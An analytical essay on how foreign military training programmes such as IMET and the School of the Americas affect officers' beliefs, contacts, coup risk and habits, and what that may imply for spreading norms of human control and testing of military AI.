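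The result on civilian control is less secure than the table suggests. *Foreign Military Training and Socialization* (Fábián and Boutton 2024), a later article on Hungarian officers, also finds that IMET graduates were more favourable to human rights and democracy. On civilian control, the third norm, it concludes that graduates do not believe the military should stay insulated from policymaking. The wording of the question may partly explain this. An officer who thinks generals should advise ministers on flood relief and one who wants military rule could both agree that the military should help form policy.

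Fabian's comparisons among the 140 graduates bear on Atkinson's conditions. Those who attended staff or war colleges scored about one point higher on democracy than other graduates, while those who took technical or tactical courses scored 0.7 points lower than the rest, which fits the idea that a course's length and content matter. Graduates who joined more social activities scored 0.9 points higher on human rights, but no higher on democracy. Fabian found no effect of shared identity, but he measured something different, namely whether graduates thought the course had helped their professional development.

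He also looked for signs that graduates had influenced their subordinates. Personnel who had not trained in the United States themselves gave slightly more liberal answers if they had served under someone who had. In an article for The World, Fabian presents this as initial evidence that the norms spread within the army. But the differences reported in his dissertation were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. In interviews, senior graduates described putting what they had learned into manuals and exercises, while more junior ones said they had mostly talked to the soldiers directly under them.

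All these surveys record what officers say when nothing is at stake. It is easy to agree that soldiers must respect human rights in every circumstance. *Soldiers' Dilemma* describes a survey experiment in Liberia that set a harder test by making respect for human rights conflict with obedience to civilian authorities.

### Selection, the main objection

The main objection to this research is that selection could produce nearly all of these results without any officer changing their mind. Selection can happen when governments decide whether to join an exchange, and again when armies decide whom to send.

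Hungary shows how this could affect the studies of whole countries. It sent its first 18 students under IMET in 1991, soon after communist rule ended, and 251 in 2004. Over the same period it also held free elections, rebuilt its institutions and joined NATO and the European Union. A statistical study would find that Hungary sent officers to America and became freer, but both followed from the country's decision to turn towards the West. By the time of Fabian's survey, most of its senior military leaders were IMET graduates, and the European Union was investigating whether the government had restricted the press and civil society. The training may still have worked, since officers who accept civilian control are not supposed to stop an elected government from changing the law. This suggests that a country's record on freedom is a poor guide to what its officers believe.

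The United States also chooses which countries take part. Atkinson criticizes Washington for often barring or limiting countries with poor human rights records, and argues that it would gain more influence by admitting them. But this selection is a problem for her own results, because if Washington turns away some of the worst governments, the countries that take part will have better records on average even if their officers learn nothing.

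Atkinson replies that exchanges were not limited to democracies, since 57 highly authoritarian countries took part at some point. She also controlled for the causes of repression that earlier researchers had identified, and measured exchanges at least a year before the outcome, so an improvement in rights could not have caused the earlier exchange.

These replies deal with the simplest form of the objection, that free countries send more officers. It is harder to rule out that a country was already changing when it sent them. If a new government sends officers abroad in its first year and frees the press in its third, measuring the exchange first and press freedom later makes the exchange look like the cause. Atkinson did not control for a country's earlier human rights record, because doing so can distort results when the data have strong trends. Her model allows for lasting, unmeasured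 differences between countries, but assumes they are unrelated to whether a country joins an exchange. A stricter test would compare each country only with itself, in years with and without exchanges.

She also argues that military exchanges had a stronger effect than civilian ones. Sending many students to American universities, compared with sending few, raised the likelihood of a good record on freedoms by only 2 percent. If friendship with the United States explained the whole effect, it should appear in both kinds of exchange. However, governments decide where officers study, while families usually decide for civilian students, so military exchanges may simply be a better sign of what a government already wants.

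The replies are stronger for individual officers. Fabian, who spent three years choosing Hungarian special forces soldiers for American courses, writes that selection depended on English and physical fitness, and never on political attitudes. In almost 30 years, the American office in Budapest had asked for only three replacements among roughly 3,000 graduates. Soldiers who liked the West may still have worked harder at their English or been keener to apply.

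Fabian also found that Hungarians who had trained in other foreign countries showed no significant difference on any of the three statements. A sceptic who thinks armies simply send their more liberal members abroad would expect these people to have scored higher too. The comparison is imperfect, because courses elsewhere may have been shorter or more technical, but it suggests that something about the American courses mattered.

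Grewal offers further evidence from Tunisia, which sends its officers almost exclusively to the United States and France. In interviews, officers told him that they generally had no choice of country. The few who did have a choice had not based it on the host country's civil-military relations. This makes it less likely that officers with particular views seek out a particular host. However, their superiors may still have assigned them to hosts according to their views, and Grewal interviewed officers from only one country.

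The evidence on individuals therefore makes it fairly likely that long courses in the United States change at least what officers say about democracy, and perhaps about human rights. Jungdahl and Lambert's survey had no comparison group and Fabian's had no measurement from before the course, but their results agree despite these different weaknesses. The studies of whole countries add much less, because none measured belief and a government's own plans could explain most of what they found.

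### Extending the argument to AI

None of these researchers asked officers about AI, so applying their findings to human control and testing is an inference. But Atkinson suggested that others could use her framework to study how ideas about the use of weapons spread through contacts between nuclear physicists, a case fairly similar to that of AI engineers.

People who share her view have good reasons to be hopeful. After fifteen years of service, a major may arrive at a staff college with firm opinions on politicians, but few officers have had time to form firm opinions on how to test targeting software. Technical instructors also have an authority that a lecturer on democracy may lack. If an engineer shows a class the drone software flagging delivery lorries, a student has little patriotic reason to object. And if Atkinson is right that graduates push for the reforms that least threaten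 their rulers, testing should be easier to promote than free elections. Suppliers and impatient commanders are the most likely to resist it.

However, an officer who easily picks up an opinion in one classroom may drop it a month later after a good sales presentation. Fabian also found that graduates of technical courses gave less liberal answers on democracy, which suggests that technical teaching does not pass on wider values. This may matter little for testing, which engineers can teach as part of their trade, but it matters more for human control, which involves judgements about responsibility as well as facts about machines.

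A two-day AI seminar would clearly fail Atkinson's condition on depth of contact. It would leave no time for participants to become friends, for families to settle in, or for visitors to watch how their hosts respond when a system gives a doubtful answer. The seminar might meet the condition on shared identity if serving officers taught it, but a civilian contractor would find that harder. Meeting the condition on later position would depend on who attended. A short seminar for people who already run procurement could meet it better than a year-long exchange for majors who may never work in procurement.

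The same two days of teaching would be more likely to change what officers believe as part of a year-long staff course. The students would already know and perhaps trust their instructors, and they would have months to see whether the Americans in their seminar group took the lesson seriously.

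## The view that exchanges build contacts more than convictions

A second view of exchanges is that their lasting effect is trust between officers. A year in the same seminar group may build this trust even if none of them changes their mind. A graduate who needs help ten years later knows whom to call, and the person who answers is inclined to help.

This claim is more modest than Atkinson's. A general can dismiss civilian control as a foreign fad and still take a call from a former classmate at Leavenworth. Turkey's history suggests that contacts can last without shared convictions. The country joined NATO in 1952 and sent many officers on American courses during the Cold War, but its army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Its military ties with the United States survived both coups.

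### Why a former student might agree to help

*From Training to Influence* (2026), a *Journal of Conflict Resolution* article on Turkish officers, proposes an "extrinsic" pathway from American training to influence, based on material incentives and acceptance of American leadership. Friendship and the expectation of a returned favour are different reasons to cooperate.

Suppose an American colonel asks a foreign colleague what faults a trial of a new drone revealed. The colleague might answer because their air force needs American spare parts, or because the United States leads the alliance and its requests carry weight. Or they might answer because Americans treated them well during a year at staff college and they would expect the same help in return.

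Whether cooperation rests on incentives or friendship affects how long it lasts and who takes part. Cooperation that rests on incentives should shrink when aid stops or the governments quarrel. It should also extend to officers who never studied in the United States, since they serve the same government and fly the same aircraft. Friendships are limited to the officers who went on the exchange, but they may survive a quarrel between the governments.

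The difference between contacts and convictions became important for human control and testing in 2025, when the US government stopped promoting its own Political Declaration. Allies now have less to gain in Washington by following it. But two officers who became friends on a course in 2022 can still compare how they test software.

### How to tell friendship from incentives

An experiment could help separate the effects of friendship and incentives. Researchers would describe a request for cooperation to a group of officers, telling a random half that it came from an American and the rest that it came from some other foreigner. If friendship matters most, officers who trained in the United States should favour the American much more than colleagues who did not. If incentives matter most, having trained there should make little difference to their answers.

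Such a study would need a lot of graduates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of them took part, and that 18 of 30 would help the American while 9 of 30 would help the other foreigner. The gap is 30 percentage points. To see how much of it chance could explain, one takes each half of the group, multiplies the share who agreed by the share who refused, and divides by the number of people. The square root of the sum is the standard error:

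√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.122

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 24 points, on either side of the estimate, so it would run from roughly 6 to 54 points. The effect would be unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size would remain very uncertain. Being American would win over about one extra officer in seventeen at the low end and more than half at the high end. A host hoping to rely on its graduates in a crisis would plan very differently for those two cases.

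The choice of officers to survey would also affect the results. Graduates who have kept up with American friends may be easier to find than those who lost touch, which would make graduates as a whole look more cooperative than they are. Retired officers may be more willing to answer questions, but they no longer have any official help to give. They can say they would do a favour without facing the consequences, whereas a serving colonel might have to explain it to a superior.

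Even if graduates clearly preferred Americans, that would not prove the course was the cause, since officers who already liked Americans may have tried harder to get a place.

Graduates might also have learned on the course to accept American leadership, which would produce the same preference without friendship. Researchers could test this by adding a third version of the request, from a former American classmate of the officer. If officers helped the classmate no more than an American stranger, friendship would probably not be the reason they helped.

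### Whether contacts change a government's policy

Favours between officers matter more to a host government if they eventually influence the other government, and Martinez Machain (2021) argues in *Exporting Influence* that they can. She starts from contact theory, a theory in social psychology which holds that people who work closely together come to think better of each other's group. On her account, foreign officers who take a course with Americans befriend some of them and grow fonder of the United States. Some later reach senior posts, where they can affect policy even if the army does not govern. She tests the argument with votes in the UN General Assembly, where she expects countries that take part in training to vote with the United States more often.

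Her findings suggest that the connection is stronger in some states than in others. However, UN votes are only indirect evidence of what officers learn in a seminar, because diplomats vote on instructions from their capital. A new government that wants to move closer to Washington may both send more officers and change how it votes. Atkinson's studies of whole countries had the same problem.

Even if votes did change, friendship might not be the reason. Foreign officers whom Martinez Machain interviewed emphasised that their armed forces value American training more than training from other countries. Graduates may therefore keep up their American contacts partly to help their careers.

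Her numbers also show that contacts spread unevenly. The United States trained 72,245 people from 139 countries in 2017, down from 128,280 the year before. Afghanistan accounted for 48,400 of them. The other 138 countries had about 170 trainees each on average, in programmes that ranged from combat skills to the rule of law. When the Afghan army collapsed in August 2021, most of the contacts made through its courses lost their official use within days because the trainees no longer had jobs in the army.

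Martinez Machain's later article *School of influence* finds that training focused on human rights improves the conduct of security forces only in very limited cases. Together, her two articles fit the view that exchanges build contacts more than convictions, since a country could move closer to American foreign policy without its soldiers treating people any better.

### What contacts could carry on AI

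Martinez Machain did not study AI, but a contact might help the major whose army bought drone software tested only over desert. The major could call a former classmate who had tested a similar system over towns. The classmate might explain how many delivery lorries to include in a trial, from which angles and at what times of day to film them, and which of the supplier's figures to distrust. The two armies would not have to agree on a definition of human control. The call makes testing cheaper and better, but the major must already have a reason to test.

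Officers could also use their contacts to share reports of failures. If several armies buy the same software, the first to discover that it mistakes lorries for military vehicles could warn the others. Armies seldom like to publicise such failures, but an officer might tell a friend in confidence what the ministry would never put in a letter. The warning may go no further, though, because the friend cannot cite it when asking for the system to be withdrawn.

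Secrecy limits both kinds of help. A contract may forbid the buyer from sharing test results, and details of how a system fails are useful to an enemy. Friends can still pass on general advice about how to run a test, which reveals less than the results would.

A third kind of message, which matters most between rivals, is about whether an incident was intended. If one navy's autonomous drone ship collides with another navy's ship, each side needs to know quickly whether the other meant it to happen. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, uses a similar case to argue for military talks with China. It says that exchanging views beforehand would help each side tell an accident from an intended use of AI.

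### Confidence-building measures

Messages of this kind are confidence-building measures, a familiar part of diplomacy. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes such measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. They are meant to lower the risk that an accident or a misunderstanding leads to war. Unlike arms control, they do not limit what either side may build, and they usually have no means of enforcement.

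Cold War examples include the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Under the agreement, American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. They did not have to settle which political system was better, or even who had the right to be in a given stretch of water.

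Such proposals for military AI give officers several roles. Paragraph 23 of *Pathways to Action* includes academies and exchange visits. CNAS wants the American and Chinese leaders to order their armed forces to work out the details of principles on military AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing wants retired officers to join scholars in unofficial talks about risk and decisions in a crisis. Retired officers can speak more freely than serving ones, and may still know the people who give the orders. These proposals rely more on talks, hotlines and expert meetings than on sending officers to each other's staff colleges, so they involve much less daily contact than the seminars Atkinson studied.

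### Expert talks between the United States and China

The longest-running effort of this kind is a Track II dialogue (talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments). The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened it since October 2019. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

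One of its products shows how people can work together without agreeing. The two teams found they needed to know exactly what the other meant by common terms, so each wrote its own glossary. Brookings (2024) published the first version that August, and the teams added another term in January 2026. An American who reads the Chinese glossary may still dislike a definition but is less likely to mistake it for the American one.

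Such misunderstandings are a real danger with human control. In September 2026, shortly before a summit in Washington, two participants in the dialogue published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), he also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

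A hotline would require much less agreement than a shared definition. Qi Haotian, who wrote the chapter on military AI in Tsinghua's collection, suggests that governments use such a channel to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real and whether it is spreading, and leave blame for later. He proposes a short template for the first message, covering the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who was responsible, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain the problem. A government could complete it without revealing, or even having decided, how closely a person should have supervised the system.

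Qi also raises the possibility of limited sharing of testing and validation practices, perhaps in the future, which would bring the talks closer to the norm on testing. His colleague Sun is more cautious and recommends that the two countries build on the principles they already share and not rush into substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation. Even among Chinese experts who favour talks, there is no agreement that officers should start comparing test methods soon.

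The governments have moved in the same general direction. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, and their September meeting produced plans for a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan notes that the Chinese account of that meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American account described a dialogue on "super intelligence". On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. By mid-September, neither government had publicly endorsed Sisson and Jiang's proposals.

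Chinese officials also might not answer the hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that they refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon was drifting over the United States. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership decides how to respond, which may take days. Junior officers have little freedom to act on their own.

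This is a problem for the whole argument from contacts, because a Chinese colonel might trust an American counterpart completely and still not answer the phone. Personal trust is most useful where officers have some discretion, as the major does when asking a classmate for advice on a trial. In a fast crisis between nuclear powers, a template that the leaders had approved in advance would probably help more than a friendship.

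Contacts can reach even governments that reject the norms. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a Russian diplomat said at the UN in 2023 that while many delegations gave priority to human control, for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". Other armies would have good reason to want incident messages from such a country, perhaps more than from one that tests its systems carefully.

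### Whose wishes a contact carries

A government can use the contacts it makes through exchanges to request anything, including action that works against the norms. Martinez Machain examined whether governments vote as the United States would like, which measures American influence rather than support for any norm. The United States opposed the UN resolution on military AI in October 2025, and a government under that influence might have voted against it too.

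Contacts made on exchanges could also weaken testing in procurement. An American colonel might ask a former classmate to speed up the purchase of an American AI system before a joint exercise, and the classmate might agree out of friendship and skip the local trial. Researchers who surveyed graduates only about whether they cooperate would count this as a success.

Host governments are open about their interest in such influence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials recommend talks with China partly because the talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Participants who know this may say less, or say what they want the other side to hear. Sensible officers will be careful about telling even a friend where their army's software fails.

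China also builds contacts by hosting foreign officers. Americas Quarterly reports that in 2020 China's military colleges had five times as many students from Latin America and the Caribbean as American military colleges did. An officer in the region might have former classmates in both countries and receive opposite advice from them on the same AI system. If exchanges mainly build contacts, each host gains some influence, and having better standards gives a host no advantage.

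Defenders of this view can reply that norms sometimes grow out of practical habits. Officers who report failures to one another for ten years may come to expect it and to think less of a colleague who conceals one, which would amount to a norm. CNAS hopes for something similar between the United States and China, where exchanging views might eventually lead to agreed standards. This is plausible, but researchers would have to ask what officers expect of one another, because a count of favours granted would not show whether it happens.

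Trust can even weaken testing. If the major calls a classmate who says the drone software worked well on an American range, the major may trust that report and never test the software over a town. Another classmate might ask whether anyone has tried it over a town yet. Which answer the major gets depends on what the classmate believes about testing.

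## The view that training adds capability without restraint

A third view of exchanges is that courses teach military skills more reliably than they teach restraint. An officer who has learned abroad how to plan an operation and run a staff can use those skills to defend a government or to remove one. If this view is right, exchanges could make an army more dangerous than if its officers had stayed at home.

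### How training could make an army more dangerous

Dillon Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, apply this argument to military coups. They argue that training abroad improves an officer's skills, such as secure communication and leading small units. It also gives the officer standing among colleagues and creates a circle of fellow trainees who trust one another.

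Amadou Sanogo, who led a coup in Mali in March 2012, had studied English in Texas, intelligence in Arizona and infantry tactics in Georgia under IMET. Back in Mali, he taught English, which made him well known and popular among ordinary soldiers, and he wore a US Marine Corps pin. In Gambia, three of the four junior officers who started the 1994 coup had trained in the United States a few years earlier. Some of the officers behind Guinea's 2008 coup had trained in Germany and spoke German to one another.

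A government can't easily offset these gains, because training frees up little money and the skills stay with the officers. If the United States gives it trucks instead, the government can spend the money it saves on a presidential guard or higher pay for loyal generals.

The argument's last step is that restraint grows more slowly than capability. Cantin (2022), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Foreign Military Training*, a collection of essays for a Canadian defence institute, warns that an army can gain military capacity faster than it absorbs norms. In the same collection, Dillon Savage distinguishes an army's capacity to intervene in politics from its willingness to do so.

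Atkinson could be right that a year abroad changes officers' beliefs, and the country could still face a higher risk of a coup afterwards. If that risk is capacity multiplied by willingness, a course that makes officers 50 percent more capable raises the risk unless it also makes them at least a third less willing. If it made them only a fifth less willing, the risk would rise by 20 percent, because 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

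### Whether American training leads to coups

Dillon Savage and Caverley tested their argument on 189 countries between 1970 and 2009. They measured training by the number of students each country had under IMET and by spending on those students. In some models they added students from a Pentagon counterterrorism fellowship programme that began in 2002.

Military-backed coup attempts occurred in 2.7 percent of cases where a country had received no IMET training in a given year, and in 5.3 percent of cases where it had received some. The difference remained after the two researchers controlled for wealth, democracy, civil war, earlier coups and many other factors. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of training roughly doubled the estimated probability of an attempt.

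Dillon Savage writes in *Europe is training military forces in weak states* that the risk of a coup attempt in an average country rises from about 1 percent a year to 2 percent. If each year's risk were independent, the chance of at least one attempt in twenty years would rise from 18 percent to 33 percent.

Other results fit this explanation. American military aid other than training had no clear link with coups, and training had no link with coups that lacked military backing. The link between training and military-backed coups held even among democracies, where one would expect lessons on civilian control to work best. Ruby and Gibler, who had found the opposite, studied only senior officers, most of whom attended at their own governments' expense.

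The finding looked less general once researchers had better data. McLauchlin and colleagues repeated the analysis with their records of 34 American programmes. According to Inkstick Media's (2022) summary of the article, they still found a link with IMET but none with the other programmes they examined. A 2020 policy brief for Canada's Network for Strategic Analysis, by some of the same researchers, also reported no link between coups and American training as a whole.

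The choice of programmes changes the result partly because IMET is small. It accounts for 14 percent of American spending on foreign training and 11 percent of the people trained. Many of the people trained through other programmes will never be in a position to lead a coup, so a study that counts all trainees together could easily miss a real effect of IMET.

But dilution can't explain why the other programmes showed no link when the researchers looked at them separately. Dillon Savage and Caverley chose IMET as a hard test of their theory because it teaches civilian control explicitly. They expected programmes with less of this teaching to have a stronger link with coups. That prediction failed, which is a serious problem for the idea that military skill by itself makes coups more likely.

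IMET may be different because it favours officers with good prospects, who are better placed to lead a coup. But McLauchlin and colleagues found no link between coups and training at the Pentagon's regional centres, which also teach senior officers, though alongside civilians.

The choice of countries may matter too. Many rich countries can't receive IMET grants, and the United States has used the programme to support new democracies, where coups are fairly common. Dillon Savage and Caverley allowed for wealth and democracy but acknowledge that their methods can't rule out every hidden difference. Another American policy works in the opposite direction, because Washington must cut off IMET when an army overthrows an elected government. Some countries therefore lose their training just when another coup is most likely.

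Dillon Savage has since called the reanalysis excellent. He accepts that IMET may be distinctive, either in its content or in how countries come to take part. The new data begin in 1999, so they can't show whether other programmes contributed to coups during the Cold War.

Lists of coup leaders are weaker evidence than either study. The Intercept's *After Training African Coup Leaders, Pentagon Blames Russia for African Coups* (2024) counted 15 coup leaders with American training, but not the American-trained officers who never attempted a coup. Many ambitious officers train in several countries. The Conversation's *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?* (2020) notes that the group behind Mali's 2020 coup reportedly included officers who had trained in the United States, France, Germany and Russia. A Nigerian officer quoted in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *To Coup or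 Not to Coup* called it "laughable" to blame the Americans for the coup in Niger, since Nigeria had also trained some of the plotters.

The evidence therefore supports a link between IMET and coups, but not a general rule that foreign training causes them. It also does not show whether IMET helps produce coup leaders or attracts officers who would have become influential anyway.

### What the School of the Americas taught

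The School of the Americas is the most notorious case of training that may have increased abuse. The US Army founded it in Panama in 1946, moved it to Georgia in 1984 and closed it in 2000. More than 60,000 people attended, mostly from Latin American forces, and ten later ruled their countries.

*Fighting the Enemy Within* (Weeks, 2003) traces the School's teaching through its course catalogues. In the late 1950s the School still taught soldiers to make sandwiches and pies. After Fidel Castro took power in Cuba, it replaced these classes with jungle operations, military intelligence and lessons on the fallacies of communism. It added counterinsurgency, or fighting rebels in one's own country, in 1962, and interrogation in the early 1970s. The Carter administration had removed the courses on irregular warfare and interrogation by 1980, but military intelligence and psychological operations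 returned under Reagan.

In 1996 the Pentagon released seven Spanish-language manuals that the School and American training teams had used until 1991. Officials had found about two dozen objectionable passages in 1,169 pages. *Still Training to Torture?* (Blakeley, 2006) identified 17 more in a single manual. One passage suggested arresting an informer's parents, or beating the informer, to make guerrillas more likely to accept him. An official told Blakeley that only about 50 students and 25 others, mainly staff, had received any of the manuals at the School. Nobody knows how many soldiers received them from the training teams.

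The School also taught restraint, at least in its last decade. From 1989 it included human rights in every course. The minimum was eight hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army School of the Americas* (2001), though the School said almost all students received much more. Some courses lasted 47 weeks, so eight hours could be a small part of a student's training. A former instructor said students didn't take the subject seriously and associated human rights with subversives, but a former chaplain who had helped with the exercises thought the message was getting through.

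Blakeley spent two months at the institute that replaced the School in 2001. She concluded that the changes were genuine and that its human rights teaching was commendable, unlike that in most American military training.

### What its graduates did

Critics often point to El Salvador, where a UN commission cited 69 members of the armed forces for involvement in human rights violations. Of these, 48 had attended the School. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar Salvadoran soldiers had attended. El Salvador sent more than 3,000 people during the Cold War, so graduates might be common among its officers in general, including those who behaved well.

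Defenders replied that only a small share of graduates had faced accusations, which Blakeley puts at less than 1.5 percent, with nine people found guilty. But she adds that people rarely report soldiers who can punish them for it, so the true number was probably much higher. She thinks the manuals and wider American policy are better evidence against the School than lists of its graduates. That evidence shows that some of the teaching encouraged abuse, but it can't show how much abuse the teaching caused.

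Martin and Romero (2024), in *The (Unintended?) Effects of US Military Training During the Cold War*, come closer to measuring that. They studied Argentina under the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, when the army divided the country into zones. A zone commanded by a graduate of the School was 33 percentage points more likely to have reported forced disappearances than one commanded by a non-graduate. In Colombia, brigades led by graduates also had higher rates of disappearances.

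Martin and Romero use the armies' promotion rules to address selection bias. If the rules largely decide who gets a command, the government is less likely to have deliberately sent graduates to the places where it planned the most repression. The rules help less with the earlier choice of who attended the School, because an army may have picked its most hard-line officers.

Graduates in these two countries were no better at fighting guerrillas, and they did not carry out more military operations. If the School had mainly added capability, they would probably have fought at least somewhat better. The results are more consistent with the idea that the School changed whom officers regarded as the enemy.

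Martin and Romero also found that generations with more exposure to the School's graduates later became more supportive of democracy and less trusting of their armed forces. The most likely explanation is that people who had lived through repression did not want it to return, so this is hardly a success for the School's teaching.

### Why governments sent soldiers there

Scharpf (2020), in *Why Governments Have Their Troops Trained Abroad*, analysed more than 60,700 attendance records from 1946 to 2004 to explain why governments would take the risk. He treated the decision as two steps. Governments first decided whether to send anyone, and were more likely to do so after moving their foreign policy closer to that of the United States. Sending soldiers helped show Washington that they were reliable partners. They then decided how many to send, and increased the number only in response to attacks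 by insurgents.

Scharpf's findings make simple comparisons between countries harder to trust. A government facing an insurgency is likely to send more soldiers abroad for training and to treat its citizens more harshly. A study that compared only the number of graduates with the number of abuses would attribute to the School some violence that the war had caused. Comparisons within one country, such as those between Argentina's zones, avoid part of this problem.

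The findings also suggest that sending governments have more control than the capability argument tends to imply. They know that foreign training can strengthen the army against them, and accept this danger when they want an ally or need help against an enemy.

Scharpf and Dillon Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, compared types of course across 22,000 attendances at the School. Counterinsurgency courses increased soldiers' influence over politics, while training in conventional warfare stabilised civilian control. In his earlier essay, Dillon Savage explained that counterinsurgency directs officers' attention to threats at home, which they may try to address by taking on political tasks.

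This is an important correction to his work with Caverley, because both kinds of course teach military skills but had opposite effects on politics. The 2025 study also covers everyday political influence, which is much more common than coups. Its results suggest that the harm a course does depends less on how much skill it adds than on which problems it teaches officers to solve.

### What this could mean for AI

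The same thing could happen with military AI. A visiting major might spend 38 hours of a 40-hour course learning to write a contract for AI software, connect it to drones and train operators, and the other two on how such systems fail. At home, the major could get software into service much faster than before. Colleagues might also treat the major as the army's AI expert and be slower to object, much as Sanogo's pin set him apart from other officers.

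Officers could become more careful after training and still cause more harm, because they may also field more AI systems. For example, a hypothetical army might field four systems a year and fail to test two of them properly. After its officers take a course, it might field ten a year and fail to test three properly. The share of systems without proper testing would fall from 50 to 30 percent, but one more of them would enter service each year.

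The comparison between counterinsurgency and conventional courses suggests that the danger a course emphasises may matter, as well as the number of hours it spends on limits. Students may come to see testing as a delay if instructors keep returning to the danger of falling behind an enemy, but they may learn to ask for software to be tested if the main exercise involves software that fails in a new place.

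Researchers could test this view by comparing units led by graduates with similar units led by other officers, before and after the course. For each AI system, they would record when it entered service, whether anyone had tested it in local conditions, who could overrule it, and what went wrong. The view would gain support if graduates' units adopted more systems without adding tests or reviews. If testing kept pace with adoption, the view would be wrong about that course. Scharpf's work suggests comparing units that face similar threats, because armies under attack may both send more officers on AI courses and rush systems into use.

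### Whether refusing training would be safer

Defenders of exchanges can reply that an untrained force will adopt AI anyway and use it worse. Supporters of the School of the Americas similarly argued that, without it, Latin American armies would develop their own doctrines or turn to less democratic models. Officers who can't get a place on an American course may find one in China or Russia, or learn only from the company selling the software.

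This reply is strong when an army can buy a system and switch it on without much help. The major's army had already bought its drone software, so keeping the major at home would only have left it without someone who might have asked about the delivery lorries.

The reply is weaker when an army could not run the system without foreign instructors, because refusing to teach the course could then delay or prevent the system's use. The host also has some leverage, because it can first teach officers how to test the system and withhold the rest of the training until their army has tested it.

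## The view that officers copy what the host does, whatever it teaches

According to a fourth view of exchanges, the example a host sets matters more than its lessons. Officers go abroad to see how a military they admire works, and they copy what they see, including habits that no instructor meant to pass on. A host that makes visitors test a system before teaching them anything else is also setting an example.

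The political scientist Sharan Grewal, whose Tunisian interviews were discussed earlier, developed this view to explain why American training has had mixed results. Grewal argues that visiting officers absorb the host's whole pattern of relations between soldiers and politicians and take it home, including any unhealthy parts.

### Two democracies with different habits

The United States and France both accept that elected civilians command the armed forces, but their officers behave differently. In 1976 about 55 percent of American officers in one survey identified with neither main party. By 1996 that share had fallen to 26 percent. In a later survey of army officers, 81 percent said they had voted in 2008. France did not let soldiers vote between 1872 and 1945 and still does not let them join political parties.

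Former officers also hold high office more often in the United States than in France. Since the Second World War, 77 percent of American presidents and 70 percent of defence secretaries had been commissioned officers, compared with 40 percent of French presidents and 23 percent of French defence ministers.

This contrast helps test whether visitors copied their hosts. If they did, those who went to America should be more comfortable with soldiers voting and with retired generals running ministries than those who went to the other country. If they took home only a general respect for democracy and civilian control, the two groups should not differ on these questions.

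Grewal describes two ways officers could come to copy their hosts. They watch them during the course, in and out of class. After they go home, they keep following the host country through the news, old friends and official contacts. In 2019, Grewal asked Mustapha Saheb Ettabaa, a retired Tunisian major who had trained in the United States in the 1980s, whether a retired officer should be defence minister. Ettabaa pointed to the generals in Donald Trump's first cabinet.

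### What the Tunisian surveys found

Tunisia modelled its army on France's at independence in 1956 and kept soldiers out of politics. Parliament was debating whether soldiers should vote when Grewal ran his first survey, and it later let them vote in the 2018 local elections.

The first survey, in 2016, reached 72 members of an association of retired officers, nearly all of them colonels or one rank higher. Of these members, 39 had trained in the United States and 32 only in France. For the second, in 2018, Grewal used Facebook advertisements to find 253 people who said they were serving or had served. This group was younger and more junior. In it, 28 had trained in the United States, 19 had trained in France and 187 had not trained abroad.

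Respondents answered on five-point scales. The table shows how much more favourable US-trained respondents were than French-trained ones, after Grewal adjusted for rank, sex, region, support for democracy and opinions of the politicians then in office. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors he reports.

| Statement | Survey | Difference in points | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
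| Soldiers and officers should have the right to vote | 2016 | 0.71 | 0.04 to 1.38 |
| The defence minister should be a retired officer | 2016 | 0.73 | 0.23 to 1.22 |
| It is appropriate for someone in the military to vote | 2018 | 1.17 | 0.03 to 2.31 |
| The president should be a retired officer | 2018 | 1.11 | 0.14 to 2.08 |

All four differences are in the same direction, across two quite different groups. But three of the four ranges start close to zero, so the true effect could be large or negligible. The samples were also small, and in 2018 more than a third of respondents skipped the question about voting.

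The American courses did not turn most of these officers into supporters of military politicians, since only 4 percent of the retired officers agreed that the defence minister should come from the military. Much of the gap on that question must therefore be between those who objected strongly and those who objected mildly or had no view.

In the 2018 survey, people trained in France gave much the same answers as those who had never trained abroad. This fits Grewal's account, since a Tunisian in France would mostly have seen what was already normal at home. However, the 13 people who had trained in other Western countries were almost as favourable to voting as those trained in the United States. This may be chance, given how few they were, but it is also possible that France, rather than the United States, is the unusual host.

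### Whether these officers were different before they left

Tunisian officers usually trained abroad wherever there was a vacancy in their specialty. One retired general trained with the military police in the United States because the opening was there. The best graduates of Tunisia's own war college, usually seven, could choose a country. The officers Grewal interviewed said language guided these choices, and a few mentioned that they could buy a car in Germany or Turkey.

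Because officers were placed by vacancy, those who wanted a more political army had little chance to pick America for that reason. Some differences among officers could remain, since one with good English may follow American politics without going there, and some specialties may attract people with particular views.

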